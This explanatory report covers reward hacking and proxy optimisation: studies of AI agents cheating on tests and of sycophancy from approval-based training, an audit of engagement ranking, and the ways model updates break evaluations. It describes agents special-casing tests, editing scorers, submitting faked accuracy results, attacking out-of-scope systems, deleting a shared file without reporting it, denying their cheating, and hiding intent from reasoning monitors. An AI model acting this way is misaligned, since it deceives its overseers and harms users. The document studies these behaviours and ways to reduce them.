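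Losing the omitted features doesn't always make things worse overall. Neth's condition for harm, called *Actual Balance*, is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every achievable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Neth's numerical example also fits a support assistant. Let *x* be its speed and *y* its accuracy, with neither below zero. Its value is *x* + *y*, and its budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A retailer that measures only speed ends up with *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, a value of 4.25. If the assistant started at 3 on both, its value has fallen from 6, but if it started at 2 on both, its value has risen slightly from 4. A narrow target can therefore do more harm to a well-balanced service than to a poor one.

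Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a different condition, which Neth rejects for two reasons. The condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough, and it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's own result describes where maximisation ends but gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins.

Moderate optimisation of a decent proxy usually helps, and few people optimise one as far as it will go. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score rose before it fell, and picking the best of 1,000 prompts by a noisy score gives a much better prompt than picking at random. Neth also accepts that proxies may be fine if nobody optimises too hard. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy keeps rising after the true value peaks.

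In simulated games, researchers can measure both the proxy and the outcome it stands for. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of grid games for language models. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and some also have a separate hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. In a boat race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off it. It averaged 12.7 points of hidden reward, against 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. GPT-5-mini's strategy also earned less observed reward, 9.4 points against 24.1, so it was a poor way to raise even the proxy.

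The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. These models had scored near the minimum before training. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward in the boat race but roughly zero hidden reward. In another game, an agent that takes a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, although the designer wants it to avoid the shortcut at all times. In this game, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden points, so training on the observed reward also improved the hidden reward, though by less.

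Çağatan and Zhao tried to close the gap with feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and more randomness in the agent's choices. None of these worked. The models were competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and then rarely or never tried the strategy the designer intended.

Part of the gap arose because the prompts didn't state the goal of the game. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the best model reached without instructions. Games this small can't show how often agents cheat on real work, but other researchers have measured that directly.

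### Training a chatbot on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to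 the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

Before release, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related problems, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and chose to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

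The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on the same signal that the update had added to training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery attracts approving clicks, it raises both the training reward and the test result, so the test result adds little evidence beyond the reward. The testers' impressions didn't depend on those clicks.

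OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unwanted personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. The company published these plans four days after the rollback began, too early to report whether they worked.

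### Ranking posts by engagement

What users click on can also differ from what they say they want when the system only selects what other people have written. Twitter, now X, ordered its main timeline by predicted engagement. In April 2023 its algorithm used ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

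In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses. The differences below compare the engagement timeline with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

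| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

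Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement timeline, so the proxy did track use. But users said they wanted its tweets barely more than those in the chronological timeline overall, and they wanted its political tweets less. An operator who looked only at the overall average would have missed the fall for political tweets. The chronological timeline already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so those choices can't explain the difference.

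Milli and colleagues also reordered each participant's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The top ten tweets in the new order were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement timeline. But much of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Stated preference is also a proxy, and a platform that optimised it might show people more of what they already believe.

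The audit measured short-term effects on a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It doesn't show that the ranking made anyone more hostile in the long run. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant change in users' feelings towards the other political side over periods of up to three months.

### Limiting the damage at the source

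The most direct remedy is to optimise less, by trying fewer candidates, stopping training early or penalising divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Kwa and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence can fail if the errors have heavy tails. Capping the score prevents this failure but can distort the goal. For example, an automated trader with capped rewards may receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

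Trying fewer prompts can also mean choosing a worse one. If the retailer's developers tried 20 instead of 1,000, the expected quality of the winner would drop from 2.3 to 1.3 standard deviations above average, assuming independent normal errors. That loss is worth accepting if they suspect that the highest scores come from prompts that exploit the judge, but not if they have checked that high scores reflect real quality.

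Using several signals makes gaming harder, because a trick that raises one may lower another. The retailer could accept a new prompt only if the judge's pass rate rises, correct refunds don't fall and repeat contacts don't increase. Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, according to research that Aouad and colleagues cite. Neth points out that even a large set of proxies misses whatever nobody can measure. The weights also matter. In the GPT-4o update, extra signals diluted the one that had restrained the model.

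Developers can also update the proxy as the system changes, by collecting fresh human judgements on the optimised model's answers, retraining the reward model and then continuing to optimise. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant from round to round. They had not tested this, and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short. Retraining corrects errors the reward model makes on new kinds of answers, but the highest-scoring answers will still tend to be ones it overrates by chance.

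To find out how good the winner is, operators need a measure that wasn't used to select it. Garrabrant recommends optimising one proxy and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the winner scores 4.6 on the judge that selected it. A second measure with equally large but independent errors would give 2.3 on average, which is the winner's true value. If the two measures' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second would average 3.4 and reveal only half of the exaggeration. The errors of two judging models with similar training may well be that correlated, and those of approval clicks in training and in A/B tests are probably more so.

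The second measure stays independent only while nobody selects on it. If the developers discard every winner that scores badly on it and try again until one scores well, they are optimising that measure too. A monitor loses its independence in the same way when developers turn it into a training target.

The retailer could let developers tune prompts against the judge, then have staff check 200 tickets from each winning prompt before release, using tickets the developers never see. If the judge's pass rate rises while the share of tickets that staff find solved falls, the tuning has gone too far. With about 80% of tickets solved, two samples of this size can easily differ by eight percentage points through chance, so the retailer would need more tickets to detect a smaller decline.

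## How do AI agents pass checks without doing the work?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can open files, run programs and often search the web, so it may be able to reach the test, the answer key or the scoring program. This gives it more ways to raise its score than a chatbot has. An AI model is *reward hacking* when it exploits a flaw in how people or programs score its work. Most known cases involve one of four shortcuts.

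An agent *special-cases* a test when it writes code that returns the expected answers for the test's inputs without solving the general problem. The retailer's assistant would do the same if it followed the refund policy only for the invented customers in the test conversations.

Other agents alter the scorer, by editing a test or changing how a program measures the result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent asked to speed up a program. The agent considered changing the number of repetitions in the speed test, which would improve the reported speed without making the program much faster.

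Agents also look up answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to benchmark questions. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a more extreme case from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

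The remaining shortcut is to report work the agent hasn't done. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a small prediction model and measure its accuracy. The agent read the program that checked submissions and noticed that the program never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, which passed every automated check. The retailer's assistant would do the same if it marked a refund as issued without sending the money.

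An action that counts as cheating in a test can be good practice at work. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug may be happy if it finds an existing fix online, but a benchmark that allows this no longer measures whether the agent can write a fix itself. NIST therefore judges a test's validity by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule and could not have known that intent.

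### Why training on checkable tasks produces shortcuts

Developers train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems with tests, and the agent attempts each task many times. If the program checks only the result, a shortcut that passes gets as much reward as a genuine solution.

In a simple model of training, a rare shortcut can become an agent's main strategy within five rounds. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 30% of the time, a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and the agent starts by using the shortcut in 1% of attempts. If each round scales the use of each strategy in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of using the shortcut triple every round. They rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 243 to 99 after five rounds, when the agent takes the shortcut in 71% of attempts. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, shortcut use would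 stay at 1%. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they too can reinforce only what the agent tries, and they favour a shortcut most when honest work often fails.

Training can reinforce harmless oddities in the same way. Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained models with a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept bringing them up. In a more direct experiment that Rogero cites, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught o3 what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then made the two conflict. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training continued.

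Thaman compared 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step jobs that could be done honestly, such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. A grader that the agents couldn't access recomputed the answers, and rule-based checks searched the record of the agents' actions for exploits. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

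The comparison most relevant to training is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of attempts (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four types of job. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the result as strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of the cause. The two Claude models had exploit rates of zero even though their training also includes reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rest of the training matters a great deal.

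Agents cheated more on harder tasks, as the simple model predicts. Thaman made harder versions of the same jobs, in which the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and left the available shortcuts unchanged. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increases for the most honest models were too small to be statistically significant individually, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates rose by chance. An operator who tests an agent only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often it will cheat on hard ones.

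Exploits also became much more common when a job had five linked steps instead of four. Thaman attributes the increase to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass has more reason to aim for something that looks finished.

### How often agents cheat in tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in hacking tests that ask a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within rules about what it may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some of its runs, although no prompt encouraged it. The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the test or probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating rates didn't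 consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

AISI used a language model to review each run and checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. AISI also read transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

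When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and they may have misunderstood the rules. By contrast, METR's earlier *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models which exploited scoring bugs disavowed such strategies when asked. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so the answers may depend on the model, the question or how clear the rule was. In both cases, a model's stated view of cheating didn't reliably show what it would do, so asking the models was no substitute for checking their work.

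METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. A model's *time horizon* is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so METR's estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

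| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

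The widest range comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results from the security company Gray Swan. It lists the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and four models with downloadable weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%.

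The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The samples are small, so the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences of a few points between the leading models therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy for them, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

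### Why the rates cannot be compared

The organisations gave their agents different work and counted different things, so these results can't be put on one scale. They don't show, for instance, that agents have become more dishonest since Thaman's tests.

| Tester | Tasks | What counts as cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Security tests with limits on what the model may attack | Any attempt to break the rules or leave the scope, even if it fails | Some runs of every model |
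| METR | Software tasks of varying length | Raising the score through bugs or forbidden strategies | GPT-5.6 Sol highest among public models on the same agent software |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios | Tampering with the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
| Thaman | Multi-step data and programming jobs | Any of six kinds of exploit, including reading a file that holds the answers | 0% to 13.9% of attempts |

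One of Gray Swan's examples would probably not count as an exploit under Thaman's rules. An agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent did free the space, and no scoring program was involved. Thaman's rules do flag an agent that reads the grader's private files, even if it also solves the task correctly.

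The studies also detect exploits differently. AISI uses a language model that interprets what it reads, while Thaman uses fixed rules that find only exploits somebody anticipated. METR points out that the wording of a task can also change the rate of exploits.

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks, but Rogero reports that METR found the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The newer model might be less honest, but it is at least as plausible that the test was unusually tempting to exploit.

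The studies that Rogero reviews also disagree about whether better models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except for Claude models, but another benchmark, SpecBench, found that better models generally cheat less. The retailer can therefore use a published cheating rate to decide how thoroughly to test an agent, but not to predict how many of the retailer's own tickets that agent will falsely mark as solved.

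### When agents see each other's accepted work

These tests mostly examine agents that work alone, but companies also run teams of agents that share files and build on each other's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether one agent's shortcut spreads to others. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass that test only by cheating, since an honest agent would fail it or report it.

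Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

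Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents may have treated the accepted label as permission, or they may simply have learned a method that works from the record.

Vaid separated them by changing only the label. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still used the method. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated themselves.

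Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been marked as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label, but 82% did if it already showed the cheat as accepted. The cheating habit carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. The habit largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

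The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) used a set-up closer to ordinary development, planting an approved test hack in a code repository and running Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the hack, so the true rate for that set-up is probably below 1.5%. This fits Vaid's result for Claude but is little evidence about other models. Claude Code never removed the hack either, so an agent that doesn't cheat may still leave an earlier false pass in place.

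Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a test that code could not pass without cheating. The 94% figure applies after a cheat has appeared and the system has approved it. How often that happens in real teams of agents is unknown.

### How far test results carry over to real use

Agents that people use at work have shown the same kinds of behaviour. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened a monitoring or review process. Rogero reports high rates of both, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models apparently broke into outside systems to cheat on a test, showed that reward hacking can also harm people uninvolved in the task.

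The largest collection of complaints, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, and the published set includes only labels with a confidence of at least 0.9. The project warns that the reports are unverified.

Only 217 of the incidents (6.0%) are labelled "reward hacking". Faked metrics account for 87 and tampering with tests for 45, though one report can have several labels. "Overeagerness", which covers agents that do more than the user asked or allowed, is by far the largest specific category, with 1,566 reports. The accompanying essay, also titled *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, applies the term reward hacking to the whole collection. It argues that training rewards agents more for finishing a task than for respecting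 limits, so overeager behaviour has the same origin as reward hacking. That may be true, but a user's complaint can't show which training reward caused the behaviour.

The collection also can't show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The published incidents come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, where programmers and people interested in AI are heavily overrepresented. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a slightly dishonest summary. Most importantly, users can't report shortcuts they don't notice.

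Reward hacking could be more or less common in ordinary use than in tests. Tests often contain temptations that much real work lacks, such as an answer file in the next folder or a task with no honest solution, although real projects also contain broken tests and impossible requests. But testers inspect transcripts and recompute answers, while operators of deployed agents often see only that a check passed. The evidence supports the conclusion that reward hacking occurs in ordinary use, but we can't infer how often from the rate in a test.

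### Telling agents not to cheat, and making it harder

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. In a 2025 experiment by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences may be noise, but none of the wordings came close to solving the problem. Vaid's agents also had a written rule against cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an admission that the test was wrong helped more. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

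There is stronger evidence for making the shortcut unavailable. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited what the agent could read, checked each step separately and varied the intermediate results. Together these changes reduced the average exploit rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the scoring process had the largest single effect. The agents could evidently solve most of the tasks without the shortcut, and took it because it was available.

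Developers can also search for weaknesses before any agent finds them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that automatically audits benchmarks. It found at least one major flaw in each of ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and achieved near-perfect scores without trying to solve any tasks. BenchJack then alternated between proposing hacks and patching them. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were still hackable on benchmarks without fatal design flaws. If BenchJack was also used to measure this share, the figure leaves out any hacks it can't find.

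An agent blocked from one shortcut may look for another. Rogero cites the developers of the Qwen models, who blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub and saw agents try other commands to get around the block. Thaman expects hardening to bring smaller gains as models improve, unless testers keep improving it too.

To harden its checks, the retailer would prevent the assistant from setting the field that marks a ticket as solved. A separate program would set it after finding a refund allowed by the retailer's policy in the payments database. The test conversations would be stored where the assistant can't read them.

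### Changing what training teaches

Hardening deals with particular loopholes, but Anthropic's research suggests that learning to exploit them can affect the rest of a model's behaviour. Rogero describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only by chatting would have missed it. Faisal reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

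The study's most successful remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then exploits the scoring is following its instructions, so training doesn't also reward it for disobeying. The method doesn't stop the hacking, but it limits the spread to other behaviour and lets developers see where their scoring is weak. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later work found gaps, so the study recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

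Penalising hacks that a monitor detects does not reliably stop them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can catch some exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so such a monitor would miss the other 28%. In research that both Vaid and Rogero cite, Baker and colleagues added such a monitor to the training reward, and models under strong optimisation kept hacking but stopped revealing their intent.

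Anthropic has some evidence that better training helps. After its agents hacked outside systems, the company looked for causes and found that what it calls biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models. It hypothesises that updated training environments led to the improvement, but it could not identify a single root cause for the incidents. Nothing in its audits before release had led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a security task with no permitted solution.

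### The case for narrower systems

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) recommends a more fundamental change, which is to confine models to clearly defined fields, such as legal work, with simpler metrics that are harder to game. He argues that developers optimise general models for imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. Training on each new task changes the weights of the whole model, so a habit learned for one measure may distort its behaviour elsewhere. Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence".

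Anthropic's findings support part of this argument by showing that a habit learned in one kind of training can spread to unrelated behaviour. Acemoglu admits that nobody can be sure overfitting to metrics is the cause. A narrower model might still cheat within its own field. A simple metric prevents gaming only if doing the work is the easiest way to raise it. Coding agents already train on some of the simplest metrics, tests that either pass or fail, and they write code to pass those specific tests instead of solving the general problem.

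Restricting what a system can do has clearer benefits than simplifying its metric. The retailer could give its assistant only the tools to look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100. It then couldn't edit its own scores or attack another company's computers, whatever it had learned in training, but it could still tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't.

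## Why do checks break when a model, prompt or judge is updated?

Even when nobody is gaming a check, it can fail through version drift, in which an update changes what its results mean. The retailer's assistant may keep its name for years while the model's provider and the retailer's developers replace most of its components.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
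| Weights | The provider retrains the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025 | Replies become longer or more flattering |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider moves requests to other chips | A few replies contain wrong words |
| Routing | A safety filter sends some messages to another model | Complaints that mention fraud get weaker answers |
| System prompt | A developer adds a length limit | Replies leave out the returns deadline |
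| Default settings | The model reasons less before it answers | Disputed refunds go wrong more often |
| Tools | The payments database renames a field | A check for refunds finds none |
| Judge | The provider replaces the judging model | Identical replies get different scores |

The retailer keeps an update that made the assistant worse if the check still passes it, and may reverse an update that did no harm if the check starts to fail it.

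### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the model's March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version to think step by step and say whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first results, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. GPT-4 also seemed to get worse at programming, as the share of its answers that the researchers classed as "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%.

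Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that both tests were misleading. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero, although neither can recognise a prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. In the programming test, the June version had put its code between marks that make a chat window display text as code. Those marks are not valid Python, so the check rejected programs that might otherwise have run.

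Chen and colleagues addressed both points in a revision that October. After they removed the marks, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the code had improved even though the check showed a collapse. The check was still right for some users, because the prompt had asked for code and nothing else, and software that ran the replies directly would have broken in June.

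The result for prime numbers was less clear. With 500 composites added, accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give. The March version recognised 70% of these composites but almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. Most of the composites in the revised test would have been divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could apparently spot these easy cases. The June version called nearly everything composite. It had also stopped reasoning step by step, and its replies averaged 4 characters instead of 638.

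Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which come from its long initial training, from its behaviour, which often changes in later, cheaper rounds of training. They saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost a capability, but they accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a lost capability, because prompts and software that relied on the old behaviour stop working.

### Requests that reach a different model

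A similar dispute arose in July 2026, when Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new safety classifier that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model's score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5, and the benchmark gave every rerouted task a zero.

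Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* found that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software benchmark, a smaller but real loss of roughly 10 points since June. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running systems, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on a benchmark of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. An operator who looked only at the software average might have expected a loss in office work too.

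*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 stayed at or near the top when testers accepted Opus 4.8's answers to prompts that Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. Someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do should leave out the rerouted requests. The retailer wants to know what its customers receive, so it should score replies from both models and record which model wrote each one.

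### Faults that the tests missed

The opposite error, in which a product gets worse but still passes its tests, is harder to document because the test results don't show it. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such cases.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August began to raise that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. On 25 August, a misconfiguration put stray Thai or Chinese characters or obvious code errors in some replies. On 26 August, a rewrite of the code that selects each next word exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable word. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, but Anthropic removed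 the workaround because it thought the rewrite had made it unnecessary.

An average score can hide faults of this size. Suppose the retailer's assistant normally solves 80% of tickets, but only 40% of those that reach a wrong server. If 0.8% of tickets reach one, the overall rate falls by 0.3 points, which is too small for an ordinary test to detect. If 16% do, it falls by 6.4 points. The harm was also uneven, since about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

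Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and releases an update to a small group first, but neither step caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task could still succeed after a bad word or two. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed more sensitive tests, said it would run them continuously on the live systems, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

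Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces another period of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
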